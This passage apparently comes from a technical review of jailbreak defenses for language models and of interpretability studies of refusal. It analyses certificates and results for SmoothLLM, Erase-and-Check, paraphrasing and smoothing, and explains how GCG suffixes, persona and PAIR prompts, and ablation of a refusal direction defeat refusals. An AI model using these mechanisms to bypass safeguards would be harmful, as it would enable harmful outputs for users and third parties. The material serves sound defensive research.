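Each term is the probability that exactly $j$ of the edits land in the suffix. The approximation ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. The SmoothLLM paper uses the number of edits instead of the suffix length in the first factor of the numerator, so its "probabilities" don't add up to one. Pratap and colleagues repeat the error. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) give the correct version in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*.

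For Llama-2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, with 96 in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the attack fails after eight changed characters, $\alpha$ is about 0.8.

The vote succeeds if at least half of the copies break the attack. Its success probability is one minus the chance that fewer than half do:

$$\Pr[\text{defended}] = 1 - \sum_{j<N/2}\binom{N}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

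With ten edited copies, the defense succeeds if at least five break the attack. If each copy has a probability $\alpha = 0.8$ of breaking it, the defense succeeds about 99.4% of the time, compared with 80% for a single copy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time, compared with 10% for a single copy. A ten-copy vote protects the model better than a single edited copy only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.42.

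#### How fragile the attacks are

Robey and colleagues report that changing 10% of a suffix's characters cuts GCG's ASR to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. These figures probably overstate the effect of editing a single copy of the prompt. According to an appendix, they came from running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies, so they seem to include the benefit of voting across the copies. With two copies, the defense fails only if both produce a jailbreak, and GCG still succeeded on Vicuna 14% to 40% of the time, depending on the type of edit. The attack must succeed on a single edited copy at least that often.

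Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the $k$-unstable assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. They found that the ASR declines gradually as more characters change, rather than dropping to zero once enough have changed, as it would if the assumption held. For GCG on Llama-2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the success rate after $k$ changes as $0.292e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$. This curve starts at about 30%, falls to 4% after six changes and levels off just above 1%. PAIR's success rate generally declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher value. However, Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the edits as applied to the adversarial suffix, which PAIR doesn't produce, so it is unclear which part of PAIR's prompts they changed.

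They propose a weaker assumption, called $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable, under which a suffix with at least $k$ changed characters still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\left[\text{jailbreak} \mid \text{at least } k \text{ suffix characters changed}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The lower bound on $\alpha$ becomes the earlier sum multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$, and the vote formula stays the same. An operator would measure how an attack's success declines, choose a tolerable $\varepsilon$ such as 5%, and read the required $k$ off the curve. But the definition applies to a single suffix, while the curve averages over many. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives one edit in twenty, and then the vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty survives every edit, and then the vote never stops those suffixes. The certificate is valid only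 in the first case, and the average doesn't show which case holds.

#### What random edits do to a fluent prompt

GCG chooses exact tokens, and changing a character usually replaces its token and sometimes neighboring ones. A fluent prompt is less sensitive to such changes. Changing 10% of its characters affects about four in ten five-letter words, but people and language models can usually still read it. In the formula, the whole prompt acts as the suffix, and the number of changes needed to destroy its meaning may be larger than the number SmoothLLM makes. If it is, the sum has no terms, so $\alpha$ is zero and the certificate gives no guarantee.

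SmoothLLM still does better against fluent prompts than this reasoning predicts. In Robey and colleagues' own test, it cut PAIR's ASR on Vicuna from 82% to 47%. The edits may damage some PAIR prompts enough to stop them from working. The vote could also help without any edits, because many jailbreaks work only some of the time. If a prompt gets a harmful answer on 30% of attempts, the chance that more than half of ten copies get one is about 5%. Robey and colleagues didn't test voting on unedited copies, which would have separated the two explanations.

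The edits also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing a patch of 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 77% to 70%, and scattered replacements lowered it to 64%. More editing would break more attacks, but with 20% of the characters changed, the model often replied that the question made no sense. The phrase-matching judge counted some of those replies as jailbreaks, so for small numbers of copies the measured ASR rose with the amount of editing.

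### Erase-and-Check: deleting the suffix

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces Erase-and-Check, which tries to remove the entire suffix. It runs a safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe, on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ deleted tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the defense blocks the prompt.

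Suppose an attacker adds a suffix $S$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so a filter that recognizes $P$ will flag it regardless of what the suffix says. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives the certificate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EC}(P+S)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{harmful}(P)\right] \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| \le d$$

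where EC and harmful are 1 if the defense or the filter, respectively, flags the text. Nobody has to run an attack to compute the guaranteed detection rate, because it equals the filter's accuracy on plain requests. A filter made by instructing Llama 2 reached 92%, and a small trained classifier reached 100% on 120 test requests. The defense correctly passed at least 97% of safe prompts with either filter when deleting up to 20 tokens.

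This result depends on the deletions. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the trained classifier directly, and 12 added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate from 100% to zero. The attack can fool the filter on the full prompt, but the defense also checks a version with the suffix removed, which the attack can't change.

The certificate is stronger than SmoothLLM's because it doesn't depend on how fragile the suffix is. It holds only if the attacker adds a limited number of tokens to a request the filter would recognize. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens added elsewhere, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a 100-token prompt, deleting up to 20 tokens from the end requires 21 checks. If the added block could be anywhere, the number rises to roughly 2,000. If the attacker can scatter six tokens through the prompt, there are about 1.2 billion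 ways to choose six for deletion. Even on the short prompts in their tests, checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

Deleting more of the prompt would not extend the guarantee to most fluent jailbreaks. One prompt in Pratap and colleagues' collection tells a story about plane-crash survivors with various kinds of expertise who exchange what they know for food and shelter. The characters, their situation and the rules for how they answer all help get the model to comply. Deleting the last paragraph leaves most of this intact, and no set of deletions is guaranteed to leave a plain harmful request, because the prompt may never contain one. The filter can still recognize the story as harmful, and a shortened version may be easier to recognize. Erase-and-Check therefore detects at least as many fluent attacks as its filter does alone, but the certificate doesn't establish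 how many that is.

### Rewriting the prompt

A paraphrasing defense has another language model restate the prompt and sends only the new version to the target. A gibberish suffix usually doesn't survive, because the paraphraser has no meaning to preserve. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT as the paraphraser and measured ASRs for GCG before and after, along with how often each model complied with the plain request:

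| Target | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removes the attack but leaves the harmful request. Vicuna then refused most requests, while Alpaca, which had little safety training, answered nearly all of them. Alpaca answered slightly fewer than it did without an attack or paraphrasing, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. A paraphrasing defense can therefore block only about as many harmful requests as the target model normally refuses, plus any that the paraphraser refuses. Paraphrasing also reduced the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by around 10% to 15%.

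Jain and colleagues tried retokenization, which keeps the text but splits some words into smaller tokens than usual. This should disrupt an attack that depends on a particular sequence of tokens, but it worked much less well than paraphrasing. GCG's ASR fell only to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco.

Ji, Hou and colleagues proposed semantic smoothing, which combines rewriting with a vote. As Pratap and colleagues describe it, the defense makes several copies of the prompt and changes each in a way that should preserve its meaning. The seven possible changes include correcting spelling, replacing words with synonyms, changing the tense, translating and summarizing. The target answers each copy, and the majority decides, as in SmoothLLM. The vote formula also applies, with $\alpha$ now the probability that the target refuses a rewritten copy.

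Self-denoised smoothing, from the same group, hides a random share of the tokens and asks the target model to fill them in. It does this for several copies and takes a vote. If $M(x,s)$ is the prompt with the tokens in a random set $s$ hidden, $D$ is the filling-in step and $f$ is the classification of the result, the defense returns the most probable class:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr_{s}\left[f(D(M(x,s))) = c\right]$$

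Its published certificate covers word substitutions in text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. For jailbreaks, the evidence comes from experiments with GCG and PAIR.

These defenses assume that a rewrite can remove the attack and keep the prompt's meaning. That is true of a GCG suffix, but in a role-play or an argument, the meaning itself gets the model to comply, and a faithful rewrite will keep it. Masking words and filling them back in has the same problem, because the visible 70% of a story about a character with no restrictions usually makes the other 30% easy to guess. A defense that rewords a prompt several times may even help the attacker by accident, since PAP works by paraphrasing requests until the model accepts one.

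This argument depends on how faithful the rewrite is. A summary might keep the whole fictional setup, or it might reduce the prompt to "the user wants instructions for making a weapon", which the target would probably refuse. The second summary is less faithful to the wording but arguably states the request more clearly. This could explain why Ji, Hou and colleagues reported strong results for semantic smoothing against PAIR as well as GCG. A rewriter that removes framing might work well against semantic attacks, but it would also damage legitimate prompts that depend on their framing, such as requests for fiction.

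### An audit of the assumptions

Pratap and colleagues tested whether these assumptions hold for semantic attacks on recent open models. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers, and added some of their own. Most of the prompts use role-play, personas, hypothetical scenarios or rephrasing. They tested six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 3 to label the answers, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

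For each defense, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption it makes about attacks and predicted what the data would look like if semantic attacks violated it. They report fixing these predictions before looking at any results. All five single-turn predictions came true by their reading:

| Defense | Predicted result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | ASR at or above the undefended rate, however many copies vote | Mean up 1.8 points: two models up, one down, three unchanged |
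| Erase-and-Check | Same ASR at every deletion depth, with a prompt's shortened versions all safe or all unsafe | 13.2% at all three depths, and no mixed results in 1,800 records |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Results follow the model's own tendency to refuse, with added noise | Mean down 2.7 points: one model down 28, another up 12 |
| Semantic smoothing | ASR at or above the undefended rate, with a prompt's copies mostly all safe or all jailbroken | Mean up 2.7 points, with votes split as predicted |
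| Perplexity filter | Almost no detections at any threshold | No detections in 3,000 records |

Mean ASR was 13.3% without a defense and between 10.7% and 16.0% with one. The individual results, in percent, vary much more:

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised | Semantic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
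| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

In a separate test that spread each harmful goal over four turns, 42% of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and a conversation monitor flagged only 12% of those jailbreaks.

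Pratap and colleagues conclude that none of the single-turn defenses protects consistently, that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defense, and that defenses sometimes make a model less safe. Their main example is SmoothLLM on Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% (p ≈ 0.03). They suggest that random typos leave a role-play scenario intact but disrupt the model's refusals, because safety training mostly used clean text.

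### Problems with the audit

Pratap and colleagues didn't run GCG or any other token-level attack on these models, so their audit can't measure the gap between token-level and semantic attacks. They also have no evidence that their versions of the defenses work on the attacks they were designed for. If SmoothLLM had stopped GCG on Phi-4 and failed on the role-play prompts, the violated assumption would be a convincing explanation. Without that comparison, a faulty implementation or badly chosen settings could produce the same failures.

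Four of the six models refused every prompt without a defense, so on those models a defense could only leave the ASR unchanged or appear to raise it. These four models account for seven of the 11 model-defense combinations, out of 30, that were found to be worse than having no defense. On Phi-4 and Granite, where the ASR could move in either direction, it fell in six combinations and rose in four. The means depend almost entirely on these two models, and none of the five defended means differs significantly from 13.3% by the kind of test the audit uses.

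Some of the increases can't be effects of the defense. Gemma's ASR rose from 0% to 5% under a perplexity filter that never fired. The filter's pipeline also included a token-ratio rule, which removed 803 of the 3,000 records. That could explain why Phi-4's ASR fell from 24% to 11%, but removing prompts can't create new jailbreaks. Erase-and-Check can also only block prompts, yet ASR under it rose from 0% to 4% on Gemma and from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1. The most natural explanation is that the models answer differently from one run to the next. The audit generated only one undefended answer per prompt, so it didn't measure this variation.

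DeepSeek's increase under Erase-and-Check may be too large to be due to chance. Its p-value is below 0.001, compared with about 0.03 for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM on the same test. Something besides the defense may therefore have differed between the defended and undefended runs, such as the generation settings or how the judge received the answers. If so, a small p-value elsewhere in the table doesn't show that a defense caused the change.

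The Erase-and-Check results also appear inconsistent with the defense's published rule, which blocks a prompt if the filter flags any shortened version of it. In 283 of the 1,800 records, the audit labels every shortened version unsafe, yet it counts 91 of these records as jailbreaks that the defense missed. If "unsafe" was the filter's label, the defense should have blocked all 283, and its mean ASR would have been about 8% instead of 13%. If the label described the model's answers to the shortened prompts, the audit tested a different procedure from the one Kumar and colleagues published. Either way, the constant 13.2% is weak evidence about their certificate.

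#### Whether SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe

The claim about Phi-4 rests on 14 additional jailbreaks among 100 prompts. Pratap and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons. With 30 combinations, a p-value of 0.03 for the largest increase is unremarkable, and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for even the ten combinations involving Phi-4 and Granite. They also used a test meant for separate sets of prompts, but the runs with and without SmoothLLM used the same 100. A paired test could give a p-value from below 0.001 to about 0.08, depending on how many of the original 24 jailbreaks SmoothLLM stopped. The prompt-level records would provide that number, but a paired test still couldn't rule out a difference between the runs unrelated to SmoothLLM.

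The other columns for Phi-4 give the claim some support. Its ASR rose under all three defenses that alter the text and take a vote, to 38%, 36% and 32%, and fell under the two that only block prompts. But these comparisons share one undefended run, so an unusually low result there would make all three text-altering defenses look worse. Voting could also account for part of the increase, because a prompt that works 75% of the time on a single attempt succeeds on a majority of ten copies 92% of the time. Even if this effect were at its strongest for every successful prompt, it would raise an ASR of 24% to only about 30%, so voting alone can't explain 38%.

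There is some independent evidence that unusual text can weaken refusals. When Jain and colleagues applied retokenization to plain harmful requests without an attack, Vicuna's compliance rose from 6% to 11% and Guanaco's from 31% to 33%, while Falcon's fell from 78% to 73%. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse normally tokenized requests, and that this doesn't fully carry over to disrupted ones. So SmoothLLM may well have made Phi-4 less safe, but the audit doesn't establish it. Repeating the undefended run several times would show how much Phi-4's ASR varies from run to run. Pratap and colleagues propose testing their explanation by editing more characters and checking whether Phi-4's ASR rises further.

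The audit's broader point is better supported. If the runs are comparable, its data rule out SmoothLLM having lowered mean ASR by more than about two points, far less than its published effect on GCG. The perplexity detector caught none of the attacks, which also fits what other studies found for fluent text. The evidence against rewriting is less consistent. Self-denoised smoothing cut Granite's ASR from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001). Pratap and colleagues attribute this to noise that happened to remove enough of the role-play. Their prediction didn't specify how far a model's ASR could move, so it fit both that fall and Phi-4's rise. If it had set a limit, Granite's result might have counted against it.

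## What each kind of attack changes inside the model

Prompt wording alone explains why most text-based defenses stop one kind of attack and miss the other. But some defenses retrain the model or monitor its internal computations, and whether they cover both kinds depends on what the attacks do inside the model. If a GCG suffix and a persuasive argument disable refusal in the same way, one fix could stop both, but if they work differently, a model trained against one may remain vulnerable to the other.

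### Directions, probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which has 4,096 numbers in that model. A layer computes its activations by adding to those from the layer before, partly through attention, the only step that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt. In a chat model, that token comes from a template that surrounds each message rather than from the user's text. The template's closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's.

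Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, and the usual way to find such a direction is to compare averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful instructions $H$ and 128 harmless ones $B$. They recorded the activation $h(x)$ for each instruction at a given layer and token, and subtracted one average from the other:

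$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

This difference of means points from the average harmless instruction toward the average harmful one. If $\hat r$ is this vector scaled to length one, the dot product $\hat r \cdot h(x)$ measures how strongly a prompt activates the direction. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of $h(x)$, so it ranges from −1 for opposite vectors, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

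Researchers test such directions by prediction or by intervention. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model will comply. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may make no use of it. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behavior changes too. Arditi and colleagues steer by adding the vector or by ablating it, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

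$$\text{addition: } h' = h + r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

In a two-dimensional example with $\hat r = (1, 0)$, ablation turns the activation $(3, 2)$ into $(0, 2)$.

The refusal direction was chosen from candidate vectors, one computed for each combination of layer and closing template token, as the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. In all 13 open chat models tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablating this direction made the model answer harmful requests it had refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

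Ablation can also be built into a model's parameters, which jailbreaks the model without changing the prompt. On Qwen 7B, this succeeded on 79% of HarmBench requests, about as many as GCG. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 80% without the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but on only 23% with it. So the single direction controls much of refusal in these models, but something else seems to maintain refusal in Llama-2 when the system prompt is present.

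### Suffixes and the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues then examined how an adversarial suffix affects this direction. They found one suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B, then tested it on 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the plain instructions activated the refusal direction strongly, and random suffixes hardly changed this. The adversarial suffix reduced the activation to about the level of harmless instructions.

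Each layer's attention is made up of separate units called heads. The eight heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction draw mainly on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal fell.

Random suffixes had little effect, so the drop must come from the suffix's content and not merely its length. The ablation results make it likely that the drop causes the model to comply, but any prompt that gets past refusal should give a low value on a direction that controls refusal, so a low value can't show what is special about GCG. A more direct test of whether the drop causes compliance would be to restore the direction while leaving the suffix in place, and check whether the model refuses again. The experiment also used only one suffix on one small model.

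*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), has much stronger causal evidence. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each optimized for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

One experiment tested which connections mattered in 1,000 successful jailbreaks by blocking attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking attention to the closing template tokens made the attack fail almost every time, while blocking other connections did so only occasionally. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks when an agreeable opening was already written for the model. This suggests that the block does more than keep the model from opening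 its answer by agreeing.

The reverse experiment used 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same instruction. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed, even though their prompts hadn't changed. Most of a GCG suffix's effect therefore passes through a handful of tokens just before the answer.

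#### How GCG compares with handwritten jailbreaks

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from each part of the prompt. Let $y$ be the total output at one layer, and $y_T$ the part that comes from a set of tokens $T$. The dominance of $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

and the scores of all the tokens add up to one. On 30 harmful instructions, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of five other kinds of suffix. These included random text, formatting requests and a handwritten jailbreak that orders the model to begin by cooperating. When a GCG attack succeeded, the instruction itself contributed very little.

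GCG suffixes differ from handwritten jailbreaks in degree. The handwritten ones also scored fairly high on dominance, and GCG generally found more widely effective suffixes when it started from them. They were commands appended to a request, so they are closer in form to GCG suffixes than most semantic attacks are. In a PAIR prompt, the request is often part of a story, so there may be no separate block of attacking tokens whose dominance one could measure.

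Among 350 GCG suffixes, those with higher dominance worked on more instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. There is also evidence that the link is causal. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's objective to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix, the share of instructions on which the average suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

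They also tested a defense that weakens this mechanism by shrinking the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two points. The test covered only GCG. Running the same defense against PAIR would be an easy way to test whether semantic attacks depend on the same connections.

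The attention results suggest why small edits break GCG. The harmful request is still readable in the prompt, and the suffix works by outweighing it at a few positions. If SmoothLLM's random edits reduce the suffix's dominance, the request should regain influence and the model should refuse. Measuring dominance before and after the edits would test this.

Dominance doesn't fully explain which suffixes work on other models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes transfer more often when they push activations further from refusal, and also when they cause larger shifts at right angles to the refusal direction. Both results are correlations, but the second suggests that the refusal direction captures only part of what a suffix changes.

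### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Since the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless instructions, it could represent either the decision to refuse or the judgment that a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use the name only to describe the direction's effect. The distinction matters because a defense can still use the model's judgment of harm if a jailbreak blocks refusal but leaves that judgment intact.

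In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. Models refuse far less often when the closing template tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt.

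A model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal can best be told apart when it makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model accepted a harmful request, its activations were close to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but close to those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. When it refused a harmless request, its activations were close to those for other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. So activations seem to group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model will refuse at the second.

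The difference of means at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so the refusals don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

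A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly triggers words associated with refusing and may not represent a decision to decline in any deeper sense. This fits GCG well, because GCG searches for suffixes that make an agreeable opening more likely, so a successful suffix should weaken whatever makes the model begin with "Sorry". But suffixes must do more than change the first few words, since Ben-Tov and colleagues could still make most attacks fail after supplying the agreeable opening themselves.

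Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. They found that the refusal signal was low overall, while the harmfulness signal remained high for some prompts. The evidence is clearest for persuasion, where a detector they built on the harmfulness signal classified 75% of successful prompts on Qwen2 as harmful. In most of these cases, the model complied even though its activations still represented the request as harmful.

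There is similar evidence for suffixes. Arditi and colleagues contrast their own result with that of *Representation Engineering*, an earlier paper led by Andy Zou, which found that suffixes did not much alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

### Results by type of attack

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harmfulness and refusal directions for three semantic attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN prompts tell the model to play a character without restrictions, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides it in a programming task. They examined only successful prompts. DAN lowered refusal but left harmfulness high. With PAIR, harmfulness fell below zero while refusal stayed active. CodeAttack lowered both to about the level of harmless prompts. They left out GCG because Arditi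 and colleagues had already analyzed that class of attack.

The PAIR result is odd because a prompt that activates the refusal direction should be refused if that direction controls refusal. Elsewhere in the paper, Chua and colleagues write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which doesn't fit their own measurement. Perhaps the activation has to exceed some threshold, or perhaps the direction matters more at other layers than at layer 27, where they took their main measurements. Until someone explains this, PAIR is evidence against the simplest account, in which every jailbreak works by weakening one signal.

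In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured the harmfulness signal for GCG and a range of handwritten jailbreaks on the same models. The signal fell for every type they examined, though only slightly on MPT-7B. GCG seems to have caused one of the smallest drops. The size of the drop didn't predict how well an attack worked. Prompts that asked for a poem, or that hid the request among distracting questions, reduced the signal most but weren't the most successful. A persona prompt called "evil confidant" reduced it only modestly on Qwen1.5-14B and succeeded about 96% of the time.

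| Attack | Measured by | Refusal signal | Harmfulness signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimized suffix | Arditi and colleagues | Falls to the level of harmless requests | – |
| GCG | Ball and colleagues | – | Falls, apparently less than for most attacks |
| Persona prompts (AIM, evil confidant) | Ball and colleagues | – | Falls |
| Persona prompts (DAN) | Chua and colleagues | Falls | Stays high |
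| Persuasion | Zhao and colleagues | Falls | Seems to stay high for most prompts |
| PAIR | Chua and colleagues | Stays active | Falls |
| CodeAttack | Chua and colleagues | Falls | Falls |

The two rows for persona prompts conflict, possibly because of the choice of layer. Ball and colleagues used the middle layers. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate clearly only in the later layers. A "harmfulness" measurement from the middle of a model may therefore also pick up much of the refusal signal, so a jailbreak that lowers only refusal would appear to lower both.

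The rows for persuasion and PAIR also differ, although both attacks use a language model to rewrite the request. This is possibly because PAIR keeps rewriting until a version works, so it can drift toward one that sounds innocent, while a persuasion prompt often states the harmful goal openly and argues for it. The studies also used different models. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction seems to vary between categories of harm, so a single averaged direction can miss harm that a model does represent.

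#### What happens once the model starts answering

Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the answer. For DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again, close to the values for openly harmful requests. CodeAttack's answers also differed from harmless ones, but much less. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can fail to represent a prompt as harmful, then represent its own output as harmful after it has begun to comply. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because they measured each group at the token where its signal peaked.

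HARC is a training method that makes the harmfulness and refusal directions activate together. If the patterns above explain why the attacks work, HARC should help against DAN and PAIR, which leave one signal active, and do little against CodeAttack. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6% and CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. But ordinary training on refusals with the same data cut PAIR's success rate to 5%, so HARC's result on PAIR isn't evidence that linking the two directions caused the drop.

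### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

A shared mechanism would be good news for defenders, because a defense aimed at it should work on attacks nobody has seen yet. Ball and colleagues argue that one exists. They collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, most of them handwritten and two based on GCG. For each type $j$ that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations at the end of the instruction when the jailbreak $J_j$ is added to a request:

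$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(J_j(x)) - h(x)\right]$$

On four models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types pointed in similar directions, with mean cosine similarities from 0.49 to 0.66. Ball and colleagues then subtracted a jailbreak vector at every token while the model ran on up to 20 successful prompts of each type. Vectors from one type blocked nearly all prompts of the other types. The GCG vector, computed from unreadable suffixes, blocked every test prompt on the three models where they tried it.

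The table gives the percentage of previously successful prompts that still worked after steering. For the third column, Ball and colleagues first removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Without harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0 | 30 | 61 |
| MPT-7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |
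| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 58 | 80 |

They also tested two Llama 3 models, but the published results without the harmfulness direction are identical for both, down to the standard deviation, so one set is probably a copying error.

Random vectors stopped between 20% and 43% of the prompts, which shows how easily even a random change can break a jailbreak. Jailbreak vectors stopped far more, and much of their advantage depends on the harmfulness direction. Removing that direction reduced their advantage over random vectors by about 70% on the two Vicuna models and Llama-2, by about half on Qwen and by almost nothing on MPT.

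#### How much the similarity proves

The cosine similarities are weaker evidence than they appear, because every jailbreak vector subtracts the same plain requests. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the average activations for two jailbreaks and $c$ is the average for the plain requests. If all three have the same length and are at right angles, so that the jailbreaks have nothing in common, then

$$\cos(a-c,\; b-c) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert c \rVert \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\lVert c \rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

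Real activations aren't this tidy, but a similarity of about 0.5 can arise just because neither jailbreak resembles a plain request. Ball and colleagues partly address this with a control. They computed a vector for translating requests into Italian, which doesn't jailbreak the models, and it was much less similar to the jailbreak vectors. But if the models represent an Italian request much as they represent the English one, $c$ mostly cancels out of that vector, so we would expect a low similarity anyway.

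The steering results are ambiguous in a related way. Subtracting a jailbreak vector amounts to adding the average plain harmful request, and a model that refuses such requests may refuse almost any prompt steered toward them. Steering would then block every jailbreak, however it works, much as adding the refusal direction made Gemma refuse to discuss yoga. The third column of the table supports this reading. Removing the harmfulness direction reduced the vectors' similarity only slightly, but on most of the models it removed half or more of their advantage in blocking attacks. So most of the geometric similarity between the vectors doesn't seem to explain why they stop jailbreaks.

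Ball and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They added jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests, and the models complied much more often than with random vectors. This shows that something in the vectors is enough to cause compliance. It could still be the same general control over refusal that Arditi and colleagues found, which different attacks might act on in different ways.

#### Evidence against a shared mechanism

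In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed from the model's activation at the last token of the prompt. They used 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns.

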